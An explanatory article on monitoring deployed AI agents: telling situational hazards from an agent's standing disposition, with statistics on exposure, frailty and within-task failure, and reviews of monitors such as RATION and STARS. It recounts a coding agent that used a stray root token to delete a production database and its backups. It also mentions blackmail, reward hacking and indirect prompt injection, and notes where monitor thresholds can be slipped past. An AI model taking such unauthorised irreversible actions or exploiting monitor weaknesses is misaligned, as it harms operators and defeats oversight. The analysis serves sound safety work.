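# Telling a dangerous situation from a risk-prone agent when monitoring deployed AI agents

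## The situation, the agent and its momentary state

An AI agent consists of a language model and its tools, standing instructions and memory, and it works on a task in steps. Companies use agents to write code, sort mail and operate parts of their computer systems. Many also run a monitor, which watches an agent's actions, written reasoning or internal activity and raises alerts. An alert concerns one step or episode. An audit is a broader assessment of an agent version, usually done to help someone decide whether to deploy it or keep it in service.

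When an agent does something harmful or sets off an alert, the cause may be the situation it was in, a lasting tendency of the agent, or both. These causes need different remedies. If an accident happened mostly because a password was exposed, and the company only replaces the agent, the next agent can still find the password.

Useful material on telling a dangerous situation from a risk-prone agent is spread across several fields: runtime monitoring, research on the propensities of language models, interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), survival analysis (the statistics of how long things last before they fail) and personality psychology.

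A case from April 2026 shows the difficulty. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) relays the account of Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies. The company was using Cursor, a coding agent, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a private area for testing code, when it hit a credential mismatch. It searched through unrelated files and found a root-level API token, a key that lets a program send commands to another company's service. It then deleted the production database and the backups stored with it through a single call to Railway, the infrastructure provider. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

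The published accounts emphasize different causes. The OECD record says the agent misinterpreted its task. A press report in the AI Incident Database (2026) emphasizes the agent's failure to halt and ask a human. Hackread cites both the misuse of the token and serious security flaws at Railway. All of these may be right, but an investigator cannot tell how much weight each deserves from one agent in one situation. That requires a comparison, which matched worlds or a counterfactual re-run can provide. Matched worlds are copies of one task that differ only in whether a hazard is present, for instance the same staging job with and without the stray token. A counterfactual re-run repeats a recorded episode with one feature changed, to see whether the behaviour changes.

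### Hazard, disposition and momentary state

A situational hazard is a feature of the present situation that makes a harmful action more likely or more damaging, whichever agent is in it. PocketOS had several. The mismatch blocked the ordinary way of finishing the task, and a powerful token lay in a file the agent could read. The call that deleted the database could also delete the backups, which probably did little to make the deletion more likely but made it far worse. An affordance is an action the environment makes available to the agent at a given step. Deleting the production database became an affordance only when the agent found the token. Exposure is how often an agent meets a given kind of hazardous situation.

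A standing disposition is how likely a given agent version is to act harmfully across a stated range of situations. Many papers call this "propensity", a word that implies a rate but no particular motive. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, uses "unsanctioned" rather than "misaligned" behaviour for a similar reason. "Misaligned" suggests that the model has different values from ours, and the study's observations often allow other explanations.

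An agent's momentary state is its internal condition at one step, such as which internal features are active and how uncertain the model is about its next word. This state may pass, and it need not reflect the agent's disposition. An agent that almost never does harm can still enter a bad state after a long run of failed attempts. A risk-prone agent, meanwhile, presumably spends most of its steps in states that look ordinary. One alarming internal signal is therefore not enough to conclude that an agent is dangerous.

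The momentary state belongs to the agent rather than the situation, even though situations produce states. Two agents can meet the same credential mismatch and be in different states, and so can one agent when an operator runs the task twice. The state can also affect behavior. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (Anthropic, 2026) found that internal representations of emotion concepts causally influence how often Claude engages in blackmail, sycophancy and reward hacking (collecting the score for a task without properly doing it).

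An agent's momentary state also does not determine its next action by itself. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (2026) tested which measurements help to predict an agent's next bad action, using Qwen, an open language model, in a text-based environment where cheating is possible. Internal activations linked to reward hacking improved on the base rate by only 0.020. The model's uncertainty about its next word improved on it by 0.102, and all the internal measurements combined with the context improved on it by 0.164. Activations did much better on explicit exploits (0.109 alone, 0.131 with uncertainty added). The pattern was weaker in two other model families.

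Such a monitor estimates next-step risk, the probability that the agent's next action is harmful, given its momentary state and its situation. A related quantity is the failure rate over time, the chance of a first failure now, given none so far. Statisticians call this the hazard rate, but the term doesn't refer specifically to situational hazards. The rate can rise during a long task because the situation gets worse, the agent's state gets worse, or both.

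### Agent, situation and interaction

A simple model keeps the agent's part and the situation's part separate. Let *p* be the probability that agent *a* commits a harmful act during a task in situation *s*. Then:

ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = agent(*a*) + situation(*s*) + interaction(*a*, *s*)

The left side is the log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that the act happens divided by the chance that it does not. The agent term is how much more or less prone this agent is to the act than a reference agent. The situation term is how much this situation raises or lowers the log-odds for the reference agent. The interaction term is how much more or less this situation shifts the log-odds for this agent than for the reference agent. Momentary state has no term because the model describes whole tasks and averages over the states an agent passes through. The model also doesn't cover severity, which needs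 a separate record.

Järviniemi and colleagues argue for working in odds. Rises from 1% to 5% and from 50% to 54% are both four percentage points, but the first is a much larger relative change. On the log-odds scale, the steps from 1% to 2%, from 5% to 10%, from 33% to 50% and from 96% to 98% are about equal, since each roughly doubles the odds.

Two invented agents make the terms concrete. Suppose that each task contains at most one harmful act, and that the agents commit them at these rates:

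| Harmful acts per 1,000 tasks | Ordinary situations | Hazardous situations |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1 | 20 |
| Agent B | 10 | 40 |
| B's rate as a multiple of A's | 10 | 2 |

B is worse than A in both columns, by a factor of ten in ordinary situations and a factor of two in hazardous ones. A single number therefore cannot describe either agent's disposition.

The same pattern appears in the model. With A in ordinary situations as the reference (log-odds −6.91), B's agent term is 2.31 and the situation term for hazard is 3.01. With those two terms alone, B would commit about 171 harmful acts per 1,000 hazardous tasks. It commits 40, so the interaction term is −1.60. If hazardous situations are the reference instead, B's agent term drops to 0.71. Neither value is more correct, because each measures B's excess over A in a different kind of situation. A report that gives an agent term is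 therefore incomplete unless it names the reference.

Which agent looks more sensitive to hazard depends on the scale. Hazard multiplies A's rate by 20 and B's by only 4, but it adds 19 harmful acts per 1,000 tasks for A and 30 for B. A is therefore more sensitive by ratio, and B by count. An operator estimating the damage from a stray token needs the counts, while a researcher asking what sets off the behaviour will usually prefer the ratios. An average over both columns changes with exposure even when neither agent changes, which is one way alert totals can be misleading.

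Researchers sometimes have good reason to leave the interaction out. Järviniemi and colleagues collected over 600,000 samples from 23 language models in 11 test environments, varying 12 features such as a threat to replace the AI or a conflict between its goal and the humans' goals. When they pool models, each pairing of model and environment gets its own baseline, but each feature has the same effect on every model. This approach needs fewer parameters and suits questions about a feature's average effect, but it is less suitable for judging one agent. A shared hazard effect fitted to A and B would fall somewhere between a fourfold and a twentyfold rise in the odds and would be wrong for both. Their own results include an interaction, since more capable models tended to respond more strongly to goal conflict, with substantial variation from model to model.

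### What a disposition belongs to

So far we have treated "agent A" as clearly defined, but in practice we have to decide whether a disposition belongs to the weights (the trained numbers that make up the language model) or to the weights with a particular system prompt, memory and set of tools. The system prompt contains the operator's standing instructions and comes before every task.

Suppose that A and B run on the same weights, but A's system prompt tells it to consult a human and B's tells it to act independently. For the company that trained the model, the table now describes one model in four situations, and B's excess is the effect of an instruction. For the company that deployed B, the excess is a lasting property of the agent, because the instruction is present on every task until somebody edits it. The rates are the same in both cases, but in the equation the first company would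 count the instruction as part of the situation, and the second would count it as part of the agent.

The system prompt can have a large effect on an agent's behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues count system-prompt instructions among their environmental factors, and the features with the largest effects included stating a goal for the AI, telling it not to do things humans would disapprove of, and telling it to act independently or to check with people. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) estimates four propensities in each model, first without inciting any level and then with prompts inciting levels from −3 to +3. The correlation between the incited and obtained levels measures how steerable the model is. One of the four propensities is ultracrepidarianism, the habit of answering beyond what one knows. A model at −2 may withhold correct answers, while a model at +2 gives confident answers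 that are often wrong. If a model is highly steerable, a level reported without its prompt is little help in predicting how a deployed agent will behave.

Memory is harder to deal with because it changes without anyone editing it. Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, study simulated people rather than working agents, but they classify systems by which inputs reach the model when it generates a response, and that method also applies to agents. Some systems give the model a fixed profile and the current situation, while others add a growing record of past interactions. An agent with such a record becomes a slightly different agent as the record grows. An auditor can freeze a copy of the memory and treat it as part of the version under test, or let the contents vary and measure across them. Either approach is defensible if the auditor reports which one they used.

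A workable rule assigns to the agent whatever stays fixed over the period a claim covers, and to the situation whatever can differ from task to task. The rule does not answer every question about PocketOS. SC Media's *AI coding agent deletes production database in seconds* describes the deletion as a curl command, which an agent can run only if it has a tool for running commands. If the tendency to keep going after hitting a blocked credential comes from the weights of Claude Opus 4.6 alone, other products built on that model may share it. If it comes from those weights combined with Cursor's instructions and tools, changing the instructions might remove it. Headline writers who blame "Cursor" or "Claude" are choosing between these explanations without evidence.

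### How psychologists met the same problem

Psychologists had a similar argument about people, known as the person-situation debate. Situationists held that personality traits explain and predict behaviour less well than most people think. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) describes some of the evidence, including experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less so. Critics disputed the experiments or revised the idea of a trait to allow for situations. Shaw and colleagues ran a similar test on language models by placing irrelevant pleasant or unpleasant passages before moral choices. The effect was largest in a small Llama model, where unpleasant passages cut the probability of the rule-following choice by over 30% on average, even when the right answer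 was clear. GPT-4.1 showed no significant effect in several of the tests, and choosing between two options is quite different from acting on a task, so these results are a reason to take situations seriously but don't show much more than that.

The debate ended with the two sides more or less combined. Most variation in trait-related behaviour turned out to occur within the same person from one moment to the next, and Harry and Feng describe a later theory in which a trait is a distribution of states around a stable level. This is similar to defining a standing disposition as a rate over a range of situations. Gordon Allport's older point, which *From Representations to Behaviors* (Zhang, Wang and Su, 2026) summarises as functional equivalence, also still holds. One tendency can produce quite different acts. An agent that hides a message in one task and mislabels a security alert in another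 may be showing the same disposition both times, and a monitor that files the two acts under separate categories would miss it.

Psychologists also measure the interaction between person and situation. Lakey (2016), in *Understanding the P×S Aspect of Within-Person Variation*, defines it as a person's score in a situation, minus that person's average, minus the situation's average, plus the overall average. In Endler and Hunt's studies of anxiety, which covered 22 samples, interactions accounted for 17% of the variance, persons for 8% and situations for 7%. The proportions differ for other behaviour. For leadership ratings, interactions accounted for 20%, persons for 10% and situations for 40%. There is no reason to expect any of these shares in language models, so they need to be measured there separately.

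Latent state-trait theory gives the most exact definitions. *A Study of Latent State-Trait Theory Framework in Piecewise Growth Models* presents a version in which the trait is the expected score given the person alone, the state is the expected score given the person and the situation together, and error is the difference between the observed score and the state. This "state" is an average for a person in a situation, so it already includes the situation's effect and differs from the momentary state defined above.

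*Making Multimethod Latent State–Trait Models for Random and Fixed Situations Accessible* (Tinhof and Mayer, 2025) explains that when the situations haven't been recorded, a person's deviation from their trait mixes the situation's general effect with the interaction between person and situation. Separating the two requires known situations that every person goes through, which matters for anyone working from logs. Separating state from measurement error also requires repeated measurements in the same situation. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) estimated that 74% of the variation in psychological profiles drawn from people's Reddit posts lay within persons. The study had three posts per user, each from a different forum, so this within-person share also includes measurement error. Repeated measurements are easier to get from agents, because an operator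 can reset one and run the same task a hundred times.

The closest precedent to monitoring comes from forensic psychology. Douglas and Skeem (2005), in *Violence Risk Assessment*, distinguish a person's risk compared with other people (risk status) from the same person's risk at a given time compared with other times (risk state). Risk status depends mostly on things that do not change, such as a history of violence. It helps a clinician decide whom to watch closely but is little help in deciding when to step in. Risk state is broader than momentary state, as is the "state" of latent state-trait theory. It depends on changeable factors such as drug use, but also on whether a weapon is available, which for an agent would be an affordance.

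Some instruments assess disposition, momentary state and hazard separately. The HCR-20, a widely studied checklist, roughly does this with ten items on history, five on current clinical condition and five on the situations a person is likely to face. But Douglas and Skeem found no instrument designed for risk state that had been properly validated. Most studies of supposedly changeable factors had measured them only once, which cannot show that a change in the factor precedes a change in risk. They also note that a clinician who checks a factor less often than it changes will miss those changes. Some human risk factors can shift within hours, but an agent's momentary state can shift from one step to the next, so a monitor meant to catch it has to check at every step.

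## What alert counts can and cannot show

Suppose agents A and B, the invented pair in the earlier table, each complete 1,000 tasks and the operator counts their harmful acts. A meets hazardous situations in 90% of its tasks, perhaps because it works on live databases, and B meets them in 10%. A commits 18.1 harmful acts (0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 1) and B commits 13 (0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 10). A has the higher count even though B commits harmful acts at a higher rate in both kinds of situation. If the operator retires A because of its count and gives its work to B, harmful acts on that work will roughly double, to 37 per 1,000 tasks.

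### Adjusting for exposure

The usual remedy is to apply both agents' rates to the same mix of situations:

adjusted rate(*a*) = Σ *w*(*s*) × *r*(*a*, *s*), summed over all kinds of situation *s*

Here *r*(*a*, *s*) is the share of agent *a*'s tasks in situation *s* that end in a harmful act, and *w*(*s*) is that situation's share of a reference mix. With an equal mix, A's figure is 10.5 per 1,000 and B's is 25. Epidemiologists call this method direct standardization and use it to compare death rates between places with different age structures.

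The same arithmetic applies to benchmark scores. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds 20% of the time on one task and 80% on another. If the first task makes up three quarters of the work, the agent's overall success rate is 35%. If the proportions were swapped, it would be 65%. Milletarì and Kundu also point out that running the same tasks more often cannot correct an unrepresentative mix.

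B would commit between 9 and 20 more harmful acts per 1,000 tasks than A if both faced the same mix of situations, whatever that mix was. With real agents, one may be safer in ordinary situations and the other in hazardous ones. The choice of mix then determines which looks better, so a report should give the separate rates as well as the adjusted one. For a deployment decision, the sensible reference is the mix that the agent will meet in deployment.

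Reweighting depends heavily on the situations an agent seldom meets. In 1,000 tasks, B meets only 100 hazardous situations and commits about four harmful acts in them, so its adjusted figure of 25 has a standard error of about 10. The gap between A and B could be chance with 1,000 tasks each, though it would be clear with 10,000. If an agent has never met a kind of situation, there is no rate to reweight. Even a long record without harmful acts only puts an upper limit on the rate.

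An agent's count can also rise while the agent improves. *Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985), a paper on population statistics, describes a population whose overall death rate rises although the rate falls in each of its two parts, because the part with the higher rate grows as a share of the whole. Similarly, if an update halved both of B's rates and the operator then trusted B with hazardous work in 80% of its tasks, B's count would rise from 13 to 17 per 1,000.

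To use the formula, a team has to log every task, including the uneventful ones, because they all count toward the denominator. Each record needs the agent version, the kind of situation and whether a harmful act occurred. The team should label situations by the same rules for every agent, preferably before anyone knows the outcome, since reviewers who know that a task went wrong tend to find hazards in it. The label should describe what the environment contained, such as "a root-level token was readable", rather than what the agent found there. The PocketOS agent found its token by searching unrelated files. If a log marks a task as hazardous only when the agent opens such a file, an agent that searches widely will appear to have faced more hazardous situations, and part of its disposition will be recorded as exposure.

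A monitor misses some harmful acts and flags some harmless tasks, so alert rates can differ from rates of harm. Suppose it catches 80% of harmful acts, and wrongly flags 5% of harmless tasks in hazardous situations but only 0.5% in ordinary ones. A then produces about 59 alerts per 1,000 tasks and B about 20. With an equal mix of hazardous and ordinary tasks, A produces about 35 and B about 46. This correctly ranks B as worse, but B's alert rate is only 1.3 times A's, while its true rate of harm at that mix is 2.4 times A's. Someone therefore has to check a sample of both the alerts and the unflagged tasks before treating alert rates as rates of harm.

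### Why a fleet can look safer when no agent has changed

Time can mislead in another way. Imagine a fleet of 1,000 agents in which half fail with probability 1% a day and half with probability 20%. The operator withdraws each agent at its first failure. On average, the fleet develops like this:

| Days completed | Agents left, 1% a day | Agents left, 20% a day | Fleet's failure rate the next day |
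|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 10.5% |
| 5 | 475 | 164 | 5.9% |
| 10 | 452 | 54 | 3.0% |
| 20 | 409 | 6 | 1.3% |

The failure-prone agents leave first, so reliable agents make up a growing share of those that remain, even though no agent has become safer. Someone who sees only the last column might conclude that the agents learn from experience or that last week's patch worked.

Survival analysts use the word frailty for unmeasured differences that affect how soon individuals fail. Vaupel and Yashin write the observed rate as an average of the two groups' rates, weighted by each group's share of the survivors:

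observed rate = π × rate of group 1 + (1 − π) × rate of group 2

In the fleet, both groups' rates stay constant and only the share π changes. In Vaupel and Yashin's own example, the reoffending rate among released prisoners falls with time since release. This might mean that each person's risk declines, or that some people were always likely to reoffend and did so early. Vaupel and Yashin also show that an observed rate can rise more slowly than the rate in either group, so a fleet's failure rate might look flat even though every agent is getting worse.

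The example uses high failure rates to make the effect visible. Bartlett, Magirr and Morris (2026) note in *Hazard ratios and their causal interpretation* that selection matters less when events are rare or the unmeasured differences are modest. If one half of the fleet failed with probability 0.01% a day and the other with probability 0.2%, the fleet's rate would fall only from 0.105% to 0.104% in ten days.

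Where failures are common, selection can also distort a randomized test of a fix. Bartlett and colleagues imagine a trial where half the patients carry an undiscovered gene that multiplies their death rate by five. The treatment halves the death rate of carriers and non-carriers alike. By time 5, carriers make up 27% of the survivors in the treated group and 12% in the untreated group, because the treatment has kept more of them alive. The treated group's death rate is then about 70% of the untreated group's, rather than half, so the treatment seems to be wearing off even though its effect on each patient hasn't changed. An operator who gives a safer system prompt to a random half of a fleet could see the same pattern. Bartlett and colleagues suggest comparing the share of each group that survives to a chosen time. In their example, 267 of 500 treated patients and 173 of 500 untreated patients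 survive to time 5.

Collecting more first failures would not show whether the agents differ from one another or change over time. Liu (2026) proves in *Rethinking Individual Risk and Aggregation in Survival Analysis* that infinitely many mixtures of individual failure curves can produce the same population curve, even if the population curve is known exactly. The proof assumes that individuals who look alike in the records still differ somewhat. The problem arises partly because each individual usually supplies at most one failure time, but an agent that runs repeatedly can supply many.

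Frailty may also come from the deployment rather than the agent. The table would be the same if all 1,000 agents were identical copies and half of them were deployed where a powerful token is within reach. To tell which is the source, the operator could swap some agents between deployments and see whether the high failure rate moves with the agents or stays with the deployments.

### One success curve, several explanations

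A similar argument concerns whether an agent becomes more or less likely to fail as it works through a single task. Most of the evidence comes from METR, a research non-profit that tests AI systems on software tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) describe how METR produces its data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Software engineers attempt each task, usually about four times, and METR combines the times of their successful attempts into one "human time". For 29% of the 228 tasks, METR had no usable measurements and used an expert's estimate instead. Each AI then attempts each task, often several times, and an automatic scorer records success or failure. The AI's success rate plotted against human time gives a falling curve, and its time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

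Ord (2025) found in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that a constant failure rate per minute of human working time fits such curves about as well as METR's own formula. If so, each agent has a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two. Ord changed his mind in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after a more flexible curve, which allows the failure rate to change with time, gave a declining rate for every model tested.

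Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that the curve cannot support this conclusion. The objection is again frailty, but among tasks rather than agents. The points for 10 minutes and 10 hours come from different tasks, and some tasks are harder per minute than others. The long tasks that an agent still completes tend to be the easier ones, so the rate appears to fall. Ord gave the same warning in a 2025 footnote.

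Zhao makes the point exact with a model in which an agent completes a task of human time *t* with probability

*p* = exp[−*Z* × (*t*/*c*)^*k*]

*Z* is the difficulty of the particular task and *c* sets the time scale. The failure rate within a task falls over time if the exponent *k* is below 1, stays constant if *k* is 1 and rises if *k* is above 1. METR's curve has the form *S*(*t*) = 1/[1 + (*t*/*h*)^β], where *h* is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness. Zhao proves that for every *k* of at least β, some spread of difficulties produces exactly this curve. If β is 0.8, for instance, *k* could be 0.8, 1 or 2. A curve of this form can therefore rule out a failure rate that falls too steeply, but never one that rises, however many tasks METR adds.

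### What a second run adds

Running each task twice supplies the missing information, because agreement between the runs shows how much the tasks differ. At a task length where an agent succeeds half the time, both runs succeed 25% of the time if the agent has a 50% chance on every task, and 50% of the time if it always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest. The more the tasks differ, the more of the apparent decline comes from the mix of tasks, and the more steeply the failure rate within a task must rise to produce the same curve.

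The algebra is short. If the runs are independent, the probability that both succeed is *p*², which doubles the exponent in Zhao's formula. Multiplying the task's length by 2^(1/*k*) has the same effect. Two successes on one task are thus exactly as likely as one success on an equally difficult task that is 2^(1/*k*) times as long. For β = 0.8:

| *k* | Failure rate within a task | Both runs succeed, at the 50% horizon | Equivalent to one run of a task |
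|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | falls | 33% | 2.4 times as long |
| 1 | constant | 36% | 2 times as long |
| 2 | rises | 43% | 1.4 times as long |

Zhao also proves a version that does not assume this formula. If the failure rate averaged from the start of the task never increases, the last column must be at least 2 at every length. A figure reliably below 2 is therefore evidence against a constant or falling rate.

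The analysis first assumes that runs of the same task are independent. Shared infrastructure or nearly deterministic outputs would make runs agree more often than independent runs would, and the analyst would then find a rising failure rate that isn't there. Pairing runs from separate batches removes the effect of anything specific to one batch, but not of anything common to all of them. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) gives some reason for worry. It reports two campaigns of repeated runs with the model Sonnet under the same configuration. In one, results varied from run to run on 25% of 87 tasks. In the other, which used 50 of those tasks, results varied on 23 (46%), compared with about 13 expected if the 50 had been drawn at random. Something outside the recorded configuration may have differed between the campaigns.

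Difficulty must also be unrelated to length, meaning that long tasks have the same spread of *Z* as short ones. Reading *k* as a change within a task also assumes that a short task behaves like the start of a long one. METR's data cannot test this assumption, because no task appears at two lengths. Without it, a *k* above 1 may mean only that difficulty grows faster than human time. Nguyen and Fithian give reason to doubt that human time is a good time scale at all, because they find that difficulty for AI hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time and then rises steadily.

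### The reanalysis of METR's data

Zhao applied the method to two METR releases, TH1.0 with 170 tasks and TH1.1 with 228. The releases share 155 tasks, so they are not independent replications. A 95% interval for 1/*k* entirely above 1 would indicate a falling failure rate, but no model had one in any of the main analyses. Zhao calls this a failure to detect a decline rather than evidence against one.

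The evidence leans towards a rising rate for the strongest models (those with horizons of at least 100 minutes). The table shows how many models have an interval entirely below 1, out of those for which Zhao could make an estimate.

| Runs and tasks compared | TH1.0 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| All pairs, only tasks with measured human times | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

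The bottom right cell shows a serious problem for the newer data. When Zhao left out the tasks whose human times were estimates, the result disappeared for all nine models that had shown it. Errors in human times or a different mix of tasks might explain this, but Zhao could not identify the cause. The test for correlation within batches was also weak, detecting a true excess correlation of 0.1 in only 5% to 13% of simulations. The intervals are not corrected for the large number of comparisons, and they depend on METR's formula having the right shape for the success curve.

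The derivation above shows that one run per task cannot establish whether failure rates rise within tasks. The claim that they do rise is much less certain, and testing it will require experiments that stop the same task at several lengths and repeat it at each length.

### From failed tasks to harmful acts

Zhao's paper is about task failure, so applying it to harmful acts is an inference. An agent can do damage while completing a task, or fail without doing any. The paper's mathematics and its warning still apply if "success" is redefined as "no harmful act so far". If alerts become rarer in the later steps of long episodes, the agents may be becoming less risky, or the dangerous episodes may already have ended. Failure-time models that score live episodes can be misread in the same way.

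The method would be much less informative in practice. If an agent commits a harmful act in 2% of runs overall, two runs of the same task are both clean 96.0% of the time when all tasks are equally risky, and 98.0% of the time when 2% of tasks always lead to the act and the rest never do. For success rates near 50%, the corresponding figures were 25% and 50%. METR's scorer records only the final result, but a monitor can also record the step at which a harmful act occurred. A team that repeats one task many times can therefore plot the failure rate by step for that task alone, which removes differences between tasks. Differences between runs remain, since an agent may take a risky path early in some runs and not in others.

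A simpler use of repetition is to re-run the tasks in which harm occurred. Suppose that harm occurred in 20 of 1,000 tasks, and the team re-runs each of those 20 tasks 20 times. If every task carries the same 2% risk, about 8 of the 400 new runs should produce harm. If those 20 tasks cause harm whenever this agent attempts them, all 400 will. The team has to exclude the original runs from the calculation because it chose these tasks for their bad outcome. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* found a corresponding bias in benchmark scores. Recorded failures tended to be worse than repeat runs of the same task, and recorded successes tended to be better.

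### Logs and repeat runs for a monitoring team

Besides the task records needed for reweighting, a team that wants to study change over time should log the step of every alert and harmful act, the step at which each episode ended, and why it ended. If the monitor blocks an episode at step 30, the team can't know what would have happened at step 31, and counting the episode as a safe completion would make later steps look safer than they are. Agents that the operator has withdrawn must stay in the data. Agents and deployments need separate identifiers so that the team can later tell whether failures followed the agent or the deployment. For repeat runs, the log should also include the launch time and batch, the sampling settings, and a snapshot of the environment and the agent's memory.

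How many repeats to buy depends on the question. For *M* tasks with *N* runs each, Milletarì and Kundu give the variance of the average success rate as

(variance between tasks + average variance within a task / *N*) / *M*

Repeating the same tasks reduces only the variance within tasks. For Sonnet, *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* reports a variance of 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 within them. With those values, going from one run per task to five would cut the variance of the average score by about 17%, while doubling the number of tasks would halve it. These figures are for task scores, and the split may be quite different for harmful acts, but a team that only wants an average rate should usually spend its budget on new tasks.

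Running each task repeatedly is worthwhile when the team needs to know where failures concentrate. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports 20 runs of each of 507 business tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58% of single runs and solved 47% of the tasks all 20 times, so most of its successes came from tasks it solved every time. Another model, Kimi-K3, solved 94% of the tasks at least once but only 18% every time. An operator could reduce Astra's failures considerably by not assigning it certain tasks, but Kimi-K3's failures are spread across too many tasks for this to work.

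For harmful acts, a reasonable programme would re-run every task in which harm occurred, plus a random sample of the others, in isolated copies of the environment and in batches on different days. The random sample supplies the base rate and catches dangerous tasks that happened to go well the first time. A second version of the agent should attempt the same tasks, because repeats with one agent can show that its failures cluster in certain tasks but not whether those tasks are dangerous for agents in general. If both versions cause harm on a task, the team should examine the situation first. If only one does, the cause is that agent's disposition or how it responds to those particular tasks.

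## Measuring the hazard in a situation

Re-running tasks can show which ones are dangerous, but only after something has gone wrong. Operators also want to score a situation before the agent acts in it, ideally with a score that would be the same for any agent. Most scores, however, draw on something an agent did, such as proposing a tool call or producing the runs from which an analyst estimated the probabilities. Anyone who uses such a score needs to know how much it depends on that agent's behavior.

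### What to record

The record should start with what the agent can do. *The Missing Boundary* (2026), a study of how autonomous agents lose control, separates the actions an agent can execute from those its operator has authorised. An unsafe opportunity exists when the agent can execute an action that nobody has authorised, such as deleting the production database at PocketOS. A list of the permissions the company meant to grant would not have shown that the agent could do this, so a team has to check what every credential the agent can reach allows it to do.

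Each action also needs a note on whether anyone can undo it. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), which draws on 177,000 tools for agents, argues that the language model determines an agent's tendency to misbehave and the tools determine whether that tendency leads to harm. It gives sending emails, executing code and modifying databases as examples of irreversible actions. Reversibility also depends on the deployment. A deleted database can be restored if its backups are stored elsewhere, but PocketOS's backups were stored with the database.

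The team should note who wrote each text the agent will read, whether anyone besides the user could have edited it, and whether it conflicts with the user's instructions. When a tool call fails, the team should also record whether it might still have taken effect, since an agent that repeats a payment after an error may pay twice.

*The Missing Boundary* adds two features that are easy to overlook. One is goal pressure, such as an imminent release, which makes finishing more urgent without permitting anything new. The other is the loss of constraints from the agent's working context, which changes what the agent knows but not what it is allowed to do. A monitor should log both the rules in force and those still in the agent's context. The study switches pressure, lost constraints and unsafe opportunity on and off independently, which gives eight combinations. Researchers also vary incentives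 and instructions to infer an agent's propensities.

An agent's earlier steps matter because risk can build up through actions that are each permitted. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a planted log entry that induces an agent to restart a service repeatedly. Each restart is permitted, but enough of them keep the service unavailable. The paper's monitor keeps running totals of tool calls, calls that write or execute something, and tokens (the units of text a model processes). It compares each total with a threshold, the 95th percentile from harmless past runs of similar tasks. If a call would push a total over its threshold, the monitor holds the call, asks the agent to reconsider, and raises that threshold by half.

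On DTap, a security benchmark, Du and colleagues reduced the average success rate of attacks from 38.7% to 16.5%. The full system also restricts tools and enforces limits stated by the user, so this result doesn't show how much the running totals contributed. A drawback of the thresholds is that about 5% of the harmless past runs exceed each one, so between 5% and 15% exceed at least one of the three. A wordy agent also uses more tokens in the same situation, so a team should recalculate the thresholds for each agent version.

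### Scoring a single call

A skill is an installable component that lets an agent do something, such as run code or send messages. Developers can screen skills in advance by checking their permissions and origin. But a skill that runs commands may be harmless when the user wants a list of files, and dangerous when a web page contains instructions for the agent to find passwords and send them elsewhere. *STARS* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses "capability risk" for what a skill can do and "activation risk" for the danger of using it for a particular request in a particular context.

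The capability score depends only on the skill. Permission to execute code or use a database has a weight of 1.00, reading or writing files 0.65, and email 0.24. An unverified source adds more to the score than an official one, and the total is capped at 0.40.

Activation risk uses five signals, each scaled from 0 to 1. Two come mainly from the request: whether it suggests risky or destructive intent, and whether the call involves sensitive arguments. The context supplies the trustworthiness of earlier tool outputs, the risk accumulated over the run, and whether untrusted data flows into an action such as running code or sending a message. With the published settings, the formula is:

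activation risk = request score + 0.25 × gate × context score

The request score and context score are weighted averages of their signals, and the program clips the result to between 0 and 1. The gate stays low unless the skill fits the request. This could be a weakness when planted text leads an agent to use a skill unrelated to the request, because the formula would then discount the contextual evidence.

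To combine the two risks, Zhang and colleagues rescale each using the 5th and 95th percentiles of a validation set, then by default weight capability at 55% and activation at 45%. Suppose a skill has a capability score of 0.30, which rescales to 0.66. A call with an activation score of 0.20 gets a combined score of 0.64, while a call with 0.02 gets 0.39. An operator who pauses calls above 0.60 would pause only the first. At a threshold of 0.10, another of the published settings, the operator would pause every call to this skill, because capability alone contributes 0.36.

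SIA-Bench has 3,000 proposed calls, each with a request, a skill, a context and a label of allow, escalate or block. The researchers expanded a pool of seed cases with templates and a language model, and kept all variants of a case in the same split. They used 1,600 calls for training and 500 for validation. One test set of 450 contained familiar kinds of request, and another 450 contained only indirect prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in content the agent reads. The training data contained no attacks of this kind.

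Suppose a reviewer can check only the 45 highest-ranked calls in each test set. The published precision figures imply the following:

| Method of ranking | Dangerous calls found, familiar kinds | Dangerous calls found, new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | about 8 | about 16 |
| Capability score | about 9 | about 4 |
| Activation score | 8 | 24 |
| Combined score | 9 | 25 |

For familiar requests, the capability score was as useful as any other measure. For the new attack, it was worse than picking calls at random, which is good evidence that a skill's permissions are a poor guide to the danger of a particular call. The combined score was much better for the new attack, but a reviewer using it would still have missed 139 of the 164 dangerous calls.

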